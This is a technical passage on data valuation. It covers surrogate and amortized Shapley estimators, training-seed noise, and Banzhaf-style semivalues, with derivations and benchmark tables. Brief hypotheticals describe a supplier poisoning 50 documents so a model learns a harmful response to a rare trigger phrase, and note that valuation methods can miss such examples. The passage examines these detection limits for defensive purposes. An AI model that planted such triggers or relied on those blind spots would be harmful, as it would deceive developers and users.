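The trees only select the terms, and the regression then estimates their sizes. Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with other methods on eight feature-attribution tasks with 14 to 101 players, using 30 predictions per task and about 100 evaluations per player. The table ranks the methods by mean squared error, where rank 1 is best.

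| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 |
| Regression MSR | 2.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.25 |
| Tree surrogate without correction | 5.00 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 |
| SVARM | 6.75 |

OddSHAP came first on four tasks and second on the other four. Regression MSR beat it on the two tasks that involved explaining neural networks, one for text and one for images. On all eight tasks, the uncorrected tree surrogate's error was larger than Regression MSR's, by a factor of about 1.4 to 12, so even a good surrogate benefits from correction.

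All of the utilities in this benchmark were deterministic and required no retraining. The ranking therefore reflects how well the methods handle sampling error, and training noise could change it. For instance, OddSHAP's first step searches for large interactions, and with noisy scores, some of the interactions it finds will be chance effects of the training seeds.

The budgets were also large for retraining. A hundred evaluations per player would mean 10,000 training runs for 100 data sources. With 1,000 runs, OddSHAP's rule of one term per ten evaluations allows 100 terms, just enough for the single-player effects. At that budget OddSHAP is the same as Leverage SHAP, and with fewer runs it returns the tree model's own Shapley values without correction.

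### Predicting utility from the data themselves

All of the surrogates described so far take as input only which players are in a coalition. If two sources supply nearly identical data, these surrogates can learn that only from the scores. The surrogate in *DUPRE* (Pham, Sim and colleagues, 2025) compares the datasets directly, so a score from a coalition with one of the sources also helps predict scores for coalitions with the other.

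DUPRE uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown score from known ones, giving more weight to similar cases. Let u be the list of scores from trained coalitions, K the matrix of similarities between those coalitions, and k the list of similarities between a new coalition and each trained one. The predicted utility of the new coalition is

$$\hat v=k^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}u$$

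where I is the identity matrix. The noise variance σ² stops the model from fitting every score exactly. The model also gives a variance for each prediction, which is large for coalitions unlike any that we have trained on.

DUPRE measures the similarity of two pooled datasets by estimating how far the points in one would have to move to match the other. It projects both datasets onto random lines, sorts the points along each line, and compares the two sorted lists. For classification, it also accounts for the labels.

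Pham and colleagues tested DUPRE with eight data owners, which gives 255 non-empty coalitions. They trained a model on each of 100 coalitions and used the Gaussian process to predict the utilities of the other 155. The table gives the correlation between the resulting Shapley values and those from training on every coalition.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 images | California house prices |
|---|---|---|
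| DUPRE | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian process using membership only | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Neural network using membership only | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, DUPRE took about 5,900 seconds, compared with 12,500 for training on every coalition. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about five of the 28 pairs of owners were in the wrong order. That may be accurate enough to find the most valuable owners, but not to settle payments between owners with similar values.

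Choosing ten more coalitions by how much they would reduce the uncertainty raised the correlation on CIFAR-10 to 0.93, compared with 0.91 for ten random coalitions, but this difference is smaller than the variation between repetitions. Liu and colleagues mention a related method, ShaplEIG, which updates a Gaussian process as scores come in and picks each new coalition for the information it is expected to add about the Shapley values.

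The comparison did not include KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP, which could have used the same 100 runs, so it doesn't show that predicting utilities from the data is better than a simple regression on coalition membership. Comparing datasets also helped less in a harder test with 20 owners of film reviews. DUPRE reached a correlation of 0.74 from 5,000 trained and 20,000 predicted coalitions, compared with 0.71 for the Gaussian process that used only membership.

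DUPRE understates the uncertainty in a Shapley value when training is noisy and the target is expected utility. Pham and colleagues use the observed scores directly for coalitions in the training sample and count only the uncertainty in the predicted scores, but the observed scores are also noisy estimates of expected utility. Using the Gaussian process's estimate and variance for every coalition, including those in the training sample, would fix this.

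A similarity measure based on whole datasets can also miss small amounts of harmful data. Suppose two suppliers provide almost the same 5,000 documents, but one has altered 50 of them to teach the model a harmful response to a rare phrase. Only 1% of the data differ, so the measured distance is small and DUPRE predicts nearly the same effect for both suppliers. A surrogate that uses only membership does not rely on similar datasets having similar effects. A correction step like Regression MSR's would remove the bias, but the correction would be noisy unless the sample included enough coalitions in which the two suppliers had different effects.

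### Learning values from noisy estimates

An amortized estimator needs examples to learn from, and exact Shapley values are too expensive to supply them. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that rough estimates will do if they are unbiased. Let g(x) be the prediction for a player with attributes x, and let the player's rough estimate be φ̂ = φ + e, where the error e has mean zero. For any fixed prediction, the expected squared error is

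$$\mathbb E\big[(g(x)-\hat\phi)^2\big]=(g(x)-\phi)^2-2(g(x)-\phi)\,\mathbb E[e]+\mathbb E[e^2]=(g(x)-\phi)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

The middle term is zero because e has mean zero. The variance of φ̂ does not depend on g, so the prediction that minimises the expected squared error is φ, just as if we had trained on exact values. If the estimates have a bias b, the minimum moves to φ + b, and more training brings g closer to that value instead of φ.

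Noise in the estimates still slows learning. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error in which the noise variance is divided by the number of training steps. A large neural network can also memorise its examples and reproduce the noise in each rough estimate. The method works only if the network learns patterns shared by many players.

Covert and colleagues tested this on particle-physics data (MiniBooNE) and census data, with 250 to 10,000 training examples as the players. They used truncated Monte Carlo to roughly estimate each example's value, then trained a small neural network to predict those estimates from the example's features and label. With 50 sampled contributions per example on MiniBooNE, the network's predictions correlated above 0.9 with reference values from 10,000 contributions per example. The improvement over the rough estimates was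 small for 250 players and grew with dataset size.

In a further test, they valued the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using a version of the Shapley value that averages over random datasets and so also applies to images outside the training set. The rough estimates, from only five contributions per image, had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, while the network's predictions reached 0.81. If the errors in the rough estimates are independent and unbiased, reaching 0.81 by sampling alone would take about 19 contributions per image, nearly four times as many. The network's predictions for unseen images were almost as accurate.

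These savings depend on having very many players. Fifty contributions for each of 10,000 examples make 500,000 contributions, and each needs at least one training run on average unless truncation skips it. With 100 data sources, the network would have only 100 noisy examples to learn from. The method may also look more accurate than it is, because the reference values came from truncated Monte Carlo too and share any truncation bias in the network's training examples.

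### Values for each test item

*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses amortization to value training data separately for each test item. The utility of a coalition S is the probability that a model trained on S gives to a particular label for test item x. The amortized estimator takes x and the label and returns one value for each training example.

Its training needs no rough estimates of Shapley values, because it uses the KernelSHAP regression as its loss. Writing gᵢ(x) for the value predicted for player i and leaving out the label for brevity, training minimises

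$$\mathbb E_{x,S}\Big[\big(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}g_i(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

with coalitions drawn as in KernelSHAP and the predictions shifted so that they add up to the total gain. For each test item, the minimum is the list of exact Shapley values. On image datasets, by their own measure of accuracy, Sun and colleagues report average performance 2.5 to 13.1 times that of the baselines.

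Anyone who keeps 1,000 models from a KernelSHAP estimate can score them all on a new test item and solve the regression again without retraining. Fast-DataShapley presents its method as a way to avoid retraining for every new item, but that retraining is necessary only for someone who has thrown the earlier models away. Compared with keeping the models, the method saves storage and 1,000 predictions per item. That is useful for a service that must divide payments after every query, but it doesn't reduce the number of training runs for an investigation of a few outputs.

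Sun and colleagues reduce the training in other ways, which together made the estimator more than 100 times faster to train. One is to stop each run after a few epochs (passes through the data), which changes the utility. Another is to group the training examples. To value the examples in one group, the method treats each of the other groups as a single player. With 10,000 examples in 100 equal groups, this reduces the number of players from 10,000 to 199 at a time, but it also changes the game, so the resulting values may not match the original ones.

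### When similar players have different values

The proof that noisy estimates are good enough says nothing about players whose attributes don't determine their values. If several players have the same attributes x, an amortized estimator must give them all the same prediction. The one with the smallest squared error is their average value:

$$g^*(x)=\mathbb E[\phi_j\mid x_j=x]$$

Player i is then off by φᵢ − g*(xᵢ), an error that neither more training runs nor more seeds can reduce.

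This problem arises when the attributes only summarize an example, such as by giving a document's topic, length and origin. It does not arise if the attributes include the complete example, because two identical training examples have the same Shapley value by symmetry. Even then, a network may treat slightly different examples as identical, because it removes noise by smoothing over small differences.

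This problem is especially likely to affect rare harmful examples. Suppose utility is the rate of a harmful behaviour, and ten of 10,000 training examples each have a value of 0.01, together raising the rate by ten percentage points. The rest have a value of zero. If the ten share their attributes with 990 harmless examples, the estimator predicts 0.0001 for all 1,000, a hundredth of the harmful examples' true value.

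Even if the attributes distinguish the ten harmful examples from the rest, learning the difference would barely reduce the estimator's average squared error. Predicting zero for every example adds only 10 × 0.01²/10,000, or 0.0000001, to that error. If the rough estimates have a standard error of 0.01, their noise adds 0.0001, a thousand times as much. A developer watching the overall error would not notice that the estimator had missed all ten harmful examples.

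Mislabelled examples are easier to find because the mismatch between image and label is visible in the attributes and recurs across many examples. Covert and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network identified mislabelled images more reliably than the rough estimates did. This result may not carry over to a document that looks ordinary and is harmful only in combination with a few others.

Fast-DataShapley has a similar weakness because it smooths across test items. If a harmful behaviour appears only after a rare phrase, and few of the items used to train the estimator contain that phrase, the estimator may return the values for an ordinary prompt. It can still give similar training examples different values, since each training example has its own output.

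One safeguard is to compare each player's rough estimate with the amortized prediction and use more runs on players for whom the two differ widely. In the case above, though, the harmful examples lie only about one standard error from the prediction. About 1,600 harmless examples would lie at least that far above it by chance, and the check would miss around half of the harmful ones because they would lie closer. Moving the harmful examples to four standard errors from the prediction would take 16 times as many samples for every player, far more than the fourfold saving that amortization achieved on CIFAR-10.

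## How does training randomness combine with sampling error?

Each score in an estimate depends on two random draws, the coalition and the training seed. These draws are independent, so the variances they contribute add. We can therefore work out how much of the error comes from each and how best to allocate a fixed number of training runs.

### New coalitions or repeated runs?

Suppose an estimator draws M random coalitions, trains R models on each with different seeds, and averages the R scores. It then computes one term, such as a marginal contribution, from each coalition and averages the M terms to get its estimate. Let τ² be the variance of a term between coalitions without training noise, and σ² the variance that training noise adds to a term when R = 1.

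For any given coalition, averaging R runs leaves a noise variance of σ²/R. The variance between coalitions is still τ², however many seeds each one gets. A term therefore has variance τ² + σ²/R, and the average of M independent terms has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac1M\Big(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\Big)=\frac{R\,\tau^2+\sigma^2}{m},\qquad m=MR$$

For a fixed number of runs m, this is smallest at R = 1, however large the noise, because a run on a new coalition averages out sampling error as well as the noise that a repeated run would average out.

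In permutation sampling, each term is a marginal contribution with variance s² between coalitions and noise variance 2σ². The table shows the standard error for 100 players and 10,000 runs when s is 0.05 and σ is 0.03.

| Seeds per coalition | Orders | Error from sampling | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0042 | 0.0066 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0112 | 0.0042 | 0.0120 |
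| 10 | 10 | 0.0158 | 0.0042 | 0.0164 |

The error from noise is the same in every row because the estimate always averages the same number of runs. Estimating a Shapley value does not require an accurate estimate of any particular coalition's expected utility, although Wang and Jia correctly warn that one or a few runs give a very noisy estimate of it.

Noise can account for almost all of the variance in marginal contributions. Heese and colleagues studied a linear regression on twelve features, where the utility is the share of variation that the model explains. They hid features by setting them to zero and considered normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every score. The noise added 0.0002 to the variance of each marginal contribution, while the variance between coalitions was at most 0.00005 for any feature. One feature had a Shapley value of 0.0034. Estimating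 it with a standard error of a tenth of that takes about four randomly sampled marginal contributions without noise and about 1,700 with it.

### When repeated runs help

With few players, a developer can train on every coalition. Ten players form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, so 5,000 training runs are enough to cover them all and leave 3,977 runs for repeats. Sampling error is then zero, and the only remaining error comes from training randomness.

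The three-source example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose we train once on every non-empty coalition. The difference between the values of A and B is

$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(B)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(AC)-v(BC)\big]$$

where AC stands for sources A and C together. The true difference is 0.035. Each of the four scores contributes σ²/4 to the variance, so the estimated difference has a standard deviation of exactly σ. If the noise is normally distributed, the order of A and B comes out reversed with probability 4% when σ is 0.02 and 24% when σ is 0.05.

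Source C has a value of 0.022, and its estimate has a standard deviation of two thirds of σ. The estimate has a 5% chance of being negative at the lower noise level and a 26% chance at the higher one, and a negative estimate would make C look harmful.

At the higher noise level, using seven seeds per coalition reduces the chance of ranking A and B in the wrong order from 24% to 3%. This takes 49 runs if every coalition gets seven seeds, but only four coalitions affect the comparison, so 28 runs are enough.

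Repeats are also the simplest way to measure σ². With one run per coalition, the spread of the scores mixes noise with real differences between coalitions. If some coalitions get two runs each, half the average squared difference between the paired scores is an unbiased estimate of σ². With 50 such pairs and normal noise, the standard error is about 20% for σ² and about 10% for σ. A developer who knows σ² can judge how much a better surrogate or sampling scheme could help, since neither reduces the noise in a score.

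Rank correlations and other nonlinear measures can require repeated training runs on the same coalition because noise biases them. Suppose a developer tests a surrogate by correlating its predictions with scores from new coalitions, and the surrogate predicts expected utility perfectly. If the variance of expected utility across coalitions equals the noise variance, the correlation with single-run scores is about 0.71 instead of 1. Testing more coalitions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Averaging four seeds per coalition raises the correlation to 0.89, and the developer can correct for the remaining bias using an estimate of σ².

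A similar problem arises when the utility is the logarithm of the probability that training produces a dangerous model. A single run gives only a 1 if the model is dangerous or a 0 if it isn't, and the logarithm of either is useless as an estimate. The developer needs enough runs per coalition to estimate the probability before taking the logarithm.

Preparing a coalition's data can also take substantial compute, for example if the pooled data must be deduplicated and filtered. If preparation takes as much compute as *a* training runs, the best number of seeds per coalition is (σ/τ)√a. With equal variances and preparation equivalent to four runs, the best number is two.

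### How much noise reaches each player's value?

With one run per coalition, the effect of noise depends on how many scores each player's estimate uses. In permutation sampling, m runs make up m/n orders, and each order gives a player one contribution with noise variance 2σ². The noise therefore adds

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{m/n}=\frac{2n\sigma^2}{m}$$

to the variance of each player's value.

For KernelSHAP, we can start from the formula of Liu and colleagues for the leading part of the error, which assumes exact utilities. If each score has independent noise with variance σ², the formula gains the extra term

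$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\sum_{S}\frac{a_i(S)^2}{q(S)}$$

for player i. As before, q(S) is the probability of drawing coalition S, and aᵢ(S) is the coefficient of its utility in the formula for φᵢ. KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities make every coalition size contribute the same amount to the sum, 2H/n, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). There are n − 1 sizes, so the noise variance is

$$\frac{2H(n-1)}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

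Leverage SHAP draws every coalition size equally often, so the sizes contribute different amounts, but the total is the same. The table gives the multiplier of σ²/m.

| Players | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 15.0 | 134 |

The gap comes from sample reuse. As a compromise for unbiased KernelSHAP, Li and colleagues recommend drawing coalition sizes s in proportion to 1/√(s(n − s)). This lowers the 10.3 to 8.1.

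Training randomness adds the same amount of noise to group testing's estimate of the difference between two players' values as to KernelSHAP's, so group testing's poor accuracy comes from sampling error.

Suppose 100 data sources share an accuracy gain of 0.10, so the average value is 0.001. If σ is 0.008 and we want the standard error from noise to be half the average value, or 0.0005, permutation sampling needs about 51,000 training runs and KernelSHAP about 2,600. At an hour per run on one machine, permutation sampling would take almost six years and KernelSHAP three and a half months.

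This calculation assumes that the noise is independent between runs and equally strong for all coalitions, that the scores of the full and empty coalitions are exact, and that the KernelSHAP sample is large enough for the leading term to dominate. The value of σ is illustrative. The number of runs grows with the square of σ, so doubling σ to 0.016 would quadruple the runs both methods need.

The calculation also leaves out sampling error, so both figures are minimums. If marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, permutation sampling needs about 1.05 million runs to reduce the total standard error to 0.0005, and training noise accounts for only 5% of the variance. KernelSHAP needs about 4,100 runs to reach the same standard error if γ, which measures how far utility departs from additivity, is 0.4 and the length of φ is 0.03. Noise then accounts for almost two thirds of the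 variance. In general, noise makes up a larger share of the remaining error when an estimator reduces sampling error more effectively.

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP no longer have the same multiplier if the noise varies with coalition size. For example, with 100 players and twice the usual noise standard deviation in coalitions of up to ten players, the multiplier rises from 10.3 to 13.4 for KernelSHAP and to 19.3 for Leverage SHAP. KernelSHAP trains on more of these small coalitions, so it averages out more of their noise. If the noise is strongest in medium-sized coalitions, Leverage SHAP has the advantage.

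Musco and Witter tested the effect of noise by adding normally distributed noise to the predictions of tree-based models on eight datasets, using ten evaluations per feature. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.0005 to 1. At standard deviations up to 0.1, Leverage SHAP was at least as accurate as the two versions of KernelSHAP they compared it with. At 0.5 and above, where noise dominated the error, its accuracy was close to that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which was slightly more accurate in some settings on three datasets.

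This matches the calculation above, in which the two methods differ in sampling error but not in noise. However, the test involved no retraining, and the added noise had the same strength for every coalition. The noise levels are also hard to translate into accuracy, because the utilities were model predictions on scales that differed between datasets.

### Using the same seed for several runs

So far every run has had its own seed. If two runs share a seed and their noise has correlation c, the noise variance of the difference between their scores is

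$$\operatorname{Var}\big(e(S\cup\{i\})-e(S)\big)=2\sigma^2(1-c)$$

Sharing a seed therefore helps when a seed that gives one coalition an unusually good score tends to do the same for the other. If the two scores are negatively correlated across seeds, sharing increases the noise.

Permutation sampling can reduce training noise by drawing a new seed for each order and using it for every run in that order. If runs that share a seed have correlation c, the noise variance in each player's value falls from 2nσ²/m to 2n(1 − c)σ²/m, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The estimate is still unbiased for expected utility because each order gets a fresh random seed. For 100 players, the correlation would have to reach about 0.95 for permutation sampling to match KernelSHAP with independent seeds.

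KernelSHAP can use the same seed for a coalition and its complement, whose scores enter the estimate with opposite signs. Sharing the seed also multiplies the noise variance by 1 − c. But the two have no data in common, so their noise may be less correlated than that of neighbouring coalitions in an order.

When a valuation uses one seed throughout, any effect of the seed that raises every score by the same amount cancels. But the seed can also make one source more useful and another less so, and that effect does not cancel. As the number of sampled coalitions grows, the estimates therefore converge to the values for that seed, not the values for expected utility.

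For example, suppose a source's value for expected utility is 0.001, and its value for a single seed varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.002. If this variation is normally distributed, the source has a negative value under 31% of seeds. A developer who fixed one of those seeds would become more confident in the wrong sign as the number of runs grew. Two valuations with the same fixed seed might agree closely and both be wrong. Spreading the runs over K seeds divides the variance that seeds contribute to the estimate by K.

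Training runs on different coalitions can share starting weights but not an exact data order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged the outputs of language models trained on the same data. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit of varying both. Models with the same starting weights but different data orders must therefore still differ substantially in their predictions. This suggests that sharing only the starting weights between coalitions would cancel little of the noise.

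A small trial before the main valuation can measure the correlation by training a model on each of two typical coalitions with the same 20 or so seeds, then correlating the two lists of scores.

### How unstable are the values in practice?

In a 2023 study, Wang and Jia varied only the training noise between valuations. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, mislabeled 10% of them, and drew 50,000 coalitions by permutation sampling. They then trained a small convolutional network on each coalition with five different seeds and computed one set of Shapley values per seed.

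The average rank correlation between the five sets was 0.038. For leave-one-out values, which measure the accuracy lost by deleting a single image from the full dataset, it was 0.001. Deleting one image usually changes accuracy very little, so the noise hides the effect even more completely.

The extremes were unstable too. For any k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the top k% stayed there under all five seeds, and the same was true of the bottom k%. At k = 50, random rankings would give about 6%.

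Part of this instability comes from the estimator. With 2,000 players, 50,000 coalitions make up only 25 orders, so the noise gives each value a standard error of about 0.28σ. If σ was 0.01 and the images shared a gain of 0.30 in accuracy, the standard error would be 0.0028, about 19 times the average value of 0.00015. With the same number of runs, KernelSHAP's standard error from noise would be about 0.00018, only slightly more than the average value. Wang and Jia caution that their results depend on how robust each estimator is. The correlation of 0.038 therefore applies to Shapley values estimated by permutation sampling from 25 orders, and a better estimator might have given more stable rankings.

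Another of their experiments suggests how much the number of players matters. They mislabelled 10% of the examples in 13 datasets, estimated Shapley values by permutation sampling with 100,000 samples, and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values as mislabelled. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. Flagging at random would score about 0.10.

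| Players | Datasets | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.26 to 0.65 |

With 2,000 players, the estimates detected mislabelled examples only slightly better than chance. The datasets and networks also differed, so the number of players may not explain the whole pattern. But the formula does predict worse estimates with more players, since 100,000 samples make up 500 orders for 200 players and only 50 for 2,000.

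To vary the amount of noise, Wang and Jia also valued 500 CIFAR-10 images from 2,000 coalitions, averaging different numbers of runs per coalition. Their reference used 50 runs per coalition, or 100,000 in total. This isolates the effect of noise, but it would be a poor use of a valuation budget because 2,000 coalitions make up only four orders. With one run per coalition, the same 100,000 runs could cover 200 orders. If noise and sampling contribute equally to the variance of a marginal contribution, that would reduce the variance of each value by a factor of about 25.

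Changing the training settings may not be an easy way to reduce noise. In preliminary experiments, Wang and Jia found no clear relationship between the variance of the scores and settings such as batch size.

Kim and colleagues give some indication of how much language model pretraining results vary with the seed. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and fitted a curve to the loss at four model sizes. The predicted loss for an infinitely large model was 3.43 and varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds. For comparison, making the model ten times larger under a standard training recipe improved the loss by less than 0.1.

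The 0.02 suggests that differences of about 0.01 in loss could be due to the seed, but it is not an estimate of σ, because each prediction combines runs at several sizes and extrapolates beyond them. If σ were 0.01 for a single run, estimating a value of 0.002 among 100 sources with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 1,000 runs with KernelSHAP and 20,000 with permutation sampling, before counting sampling error.

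The reliability of data valuation depends on how large the noise is relative to the effect of the data. Vary and colleagues found this ratio to be much lower in BERT and GPT-2 than in their small image classifier, so correlations for language models may be higher than the near-zero ones on CIFAR-10.

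## Do alternatives to the Shapley value resist noise better?

Wang and Jia responded to the unstable CIFAR-10 rankings by questioning the Shapley value itself. They reasoned that a value that depends less on a few noisy scores would give steadier rankings. Their framework, Data Banzhaf, still averages marginal contributions but weights them differently.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both *semivalues*, which average a player's marginal contributions using weights that depend only on coalition size. If φᵢ,ₖ is again player i's mean contribution to coalitions of k other players, a semivalue has the form

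$$\psi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\omega_k\,\phi_{i,k},\qquad \omega_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\omega_k=1$$

The other semivalues keep all of the Shapley value's properties except efficiency. Wang and Jia consider this a small loss because the quantity being divided is accuracy rather than money.

The table applies four semivalues to the three-source example.

| Value | Total weight on coalitions of k others | A | B | C |
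|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | All on k = n − 1 | 0.1100 | 0.0800 | 0.0200 |
| Shapley | 1/n for every k | 0.1567 | 0.1217 | 0.0217 |
| Beta(4, 1) Shapley | Mostly on small k | 0.1833 | 0.1453 | 0.0213 |
| Banzhaf | C(n − 1, k)/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.1575 | 0.1225 | 0.0225 |

Beta Shapley, from Kwon and Zou, is a family of values whose two parameters shift the weight towards small or large coalitions. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946 to measure voting power, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964.

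In the example, the Banzhaf values add up to 0.3025 instead of 0.30, so they are not efficient. They have a weaker property called 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. A and B together are worth 0.28 whether they count as one supplier or two.

### Why a few coalitions matter so much

With 100 players, the empty coalition gets a weight of 1/100 in a player's Shapley value, while the 5 × 10²⁸ coalitions of 49 other players share another 1/100. An error in the score of one very small or very large coalition therefore changes the Shapley value far more than the same error in a medium-sized one.

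The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, and most coalitions are medium-sized. With 100 players, about 96% of the weight falls on coalitions of 40 to 59 other players.

### The safety margin

Wang and Jia measure robustness by the smallest change in the utilities that can tie or reverse the ranking of two players. Suppose player i beats player j by at least τ at every coalition size, meaning that v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) averages at least τ over the coalitions S of each size that contain neither. An adversary may alter any of the 2ⁿ utilities, and the size of the alteration is the square root of the summed squared changes. The *safety margin* is the size of the smallest alteration, across all such pairs and utility functions, that makes j's value at least equal to i's.

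The margin is τ for leave-one-out. For the Shapley value it is

$$\tau\,\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}}}$$

which is less than τ(n − 1). For the Banzhaf value it is τ·2^(n/2−1), the largest of any semivalue. With 100 players, the three margins are τ, about 70τ and about 560 trillion τ.

The proof starts by writing the difference between the two players' values as a weighted sum:

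$$\psi_i-\psi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}c_S\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big]$$

The adversary does best by changing each score in proportion to its weight. If the gap is exactly τ at every size, the change needed to close it is

$$\tau\,\frac{\sum_S c_S}{\sqrt{\sum_S c_S^2}}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when all the weights are equal. It then equals τ times the square root of the number of terms, and there are 2ⁿ⁻² terms. (Each term contains two scores that the adversary can change, and the published proof counts only one. All three margins should therefore be smaller by a factor of √2, which leaves the comparison as it was.)

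With 100 players, an adversary can reverse the Shapley ranking of players i and j by changing four scores by about 25τ each: those of the models trained on i alone, on j alone, on everyone except i, and on everyone except j. If τ is 0.001, each change is about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The same four changes would have almost no effect on the Banzhaf values.

### What the margin means for a limited number of runs

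With ten players, a developer can train on every coalition, and the Banzhaf value does resist noise better than the Shapley value. Suppose the gap between the two players is τ at every coalition size and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4τ. With one run per coalition, leave-one-out has a 43% chance of putting the two players in the wrong order, compared with 15% for the Shapley value and 0.2% for the Banzhaf value.

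With 100 players, the margin covers 2¹⁰⁰ scores, of which we can compute only a tiny fraction. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the worst possible noise and applies to exact values rather than estimates. To see what happens with m runs, we need to choose an estimator.

Theirs is called maximum sample reuse. It includes each player in a coalition with probability one half, trains a model, and repeats this m times. A player's estimate is the average score of the coalitions that contain it minus the average score of those that don't:

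$$\hat\psi_i=\frac{1}{m_i^{+}}\sum_{S\ni i}v(S)-\frac{1}{m_i^{-}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}v(S)$$

where the two counts add up to m. The number of runs needed for an (ε, δ) guarantee grows as (1/ε²) log(n/δ) in the ℓ∞ norm and n times as fast in the ℓ2 norm. For the case used before, with 100 players, an ℓ2 error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 2.9 million runs. That is fewer than the 16.6 million for permutation sampling but more than the 300,000 for unbiased KernelSHAP.

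Each of the two averages uses about m/2 runs, so independent training noise adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{m}$$

to the variance of each player's value. For the Shapley value with 100 players, KernelSHAP's figure is 10.3σ²/m. The margins differ by a factor of eight trillion, but the standard errors from noise differ by a factor of only 1.6.

The gap need not grow much with more players. Wang and Jia prove that among the semivalues then in use for data valuation, only the Banzhaf value can be estimated as the difference of two plain averages over one random sample of coalitions. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, get around this by keeping separate averages for each coalition size, much as Stratified SVARM does. Their estimator uses every score for every player, for any semivalue, and needs on the order of n log n runs for the Shapley value. Applying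 their formula to training noise gives a variance below π²σ²/m, or about 9.9σ²/m, for any number of players. The Shapley value's noise variance is then at most about 2.5 times the Banzhaf value's.

Even this advantage depends on the coalition sizes at which the players' contributions differ. If player i contributes more than player j by the same amount at every coalition size, KernelSHAP needs about 2.6 times as many runs as the Banzhaf estimator to order them equally reliably, counting only training noise. But if the gap shrinks with coalition size k as 1/(k + 1), the difference between their Shapley values is 2.6 times the difference between their Banzhaf values, and the Banzhaf estimator needs 2.6 times as many runs as KernelSHAP. The safety margin doesn't reflect this effect because its definition requires a gap of τ at every size.

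Like Stratified SVARM, maximum sample reuse is imprecise when one source dominates. If one source adds 0.30 to the score of every coalition it joins, the estimate for every other source has a standard error of about 0.0095 after 1,000 runs. Kernel Banzhaf reduces this problem by fitting a regression, as KernelSHAP does for the Shapley value. In its tests, *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) found that the method had lower error than maximum sample reuse and was less sensitive to noise added to the scores.

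### Stability and detection in practice

In the experiment with five seeds per coalition, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value and 0.038 for the Shapley value. Much of that difference may come from the estimators, because Wang and Jia used maximum sample reuse for the Banzhaf value and permutation sampling for the Shapley value. With 2,000 players, noise adds about 1,000 times as much variance to estimates from permutation sampling as to those from maximum sample reuse.

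For 100 players, replacing permutation sampling with KernelSHAP cuts the noise variance about 20-fold, and the quantity being estimated is still the Shapley value. Switching from there to the Banzhaf value cuts the variance by a further factor of 2.6. A developer troubled by noise should therefore change the estimator before replacing the Shapley value.

The same difference in estimators affects the search for mislabelled examples. The Banzhaf value had the higher F1 score on eight of 13 datasets and the Shapley value on four, and they tied on one. The table shows some of the results.

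| Dataset | Players | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.220 | 0.152 |
| Click | 1,000 | 0.206 | 0.116 |
| Vehicle | 200 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Fraud | 200 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Wind | 200 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The Banzhaf value won on all four datasets with at least 1,000 players, where permutation sampling is noisiest. Of the eight datasets with 200 players, it won on four by 0.01 to 0.04, which is within the standard errors, and lost on the other four by 0.09 to 0.21.

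Wang and Jia also used the values to decide how often each example should appear in training. Banzhaf weights gave higher test accuracy than Shapley weights on 12 of the 13 datasets and tied on the other. The difference was at most 0.024. It reached 0.024 on the Fraud data (0.923 against 0.899), even though the Shapley value was much better at finding that dataset's wrong labels.

### The case for weighted Banzhaf values

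Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, challenged the claim that the Banzhaf value is the most robust. They studied a family in which each other player joins the coalition with probability w. The ordinary Banzhaf value has w = 0.5, and leave-one-out has w = 1. Averaging over all w from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\psi_i^{(w)}\,dw$$

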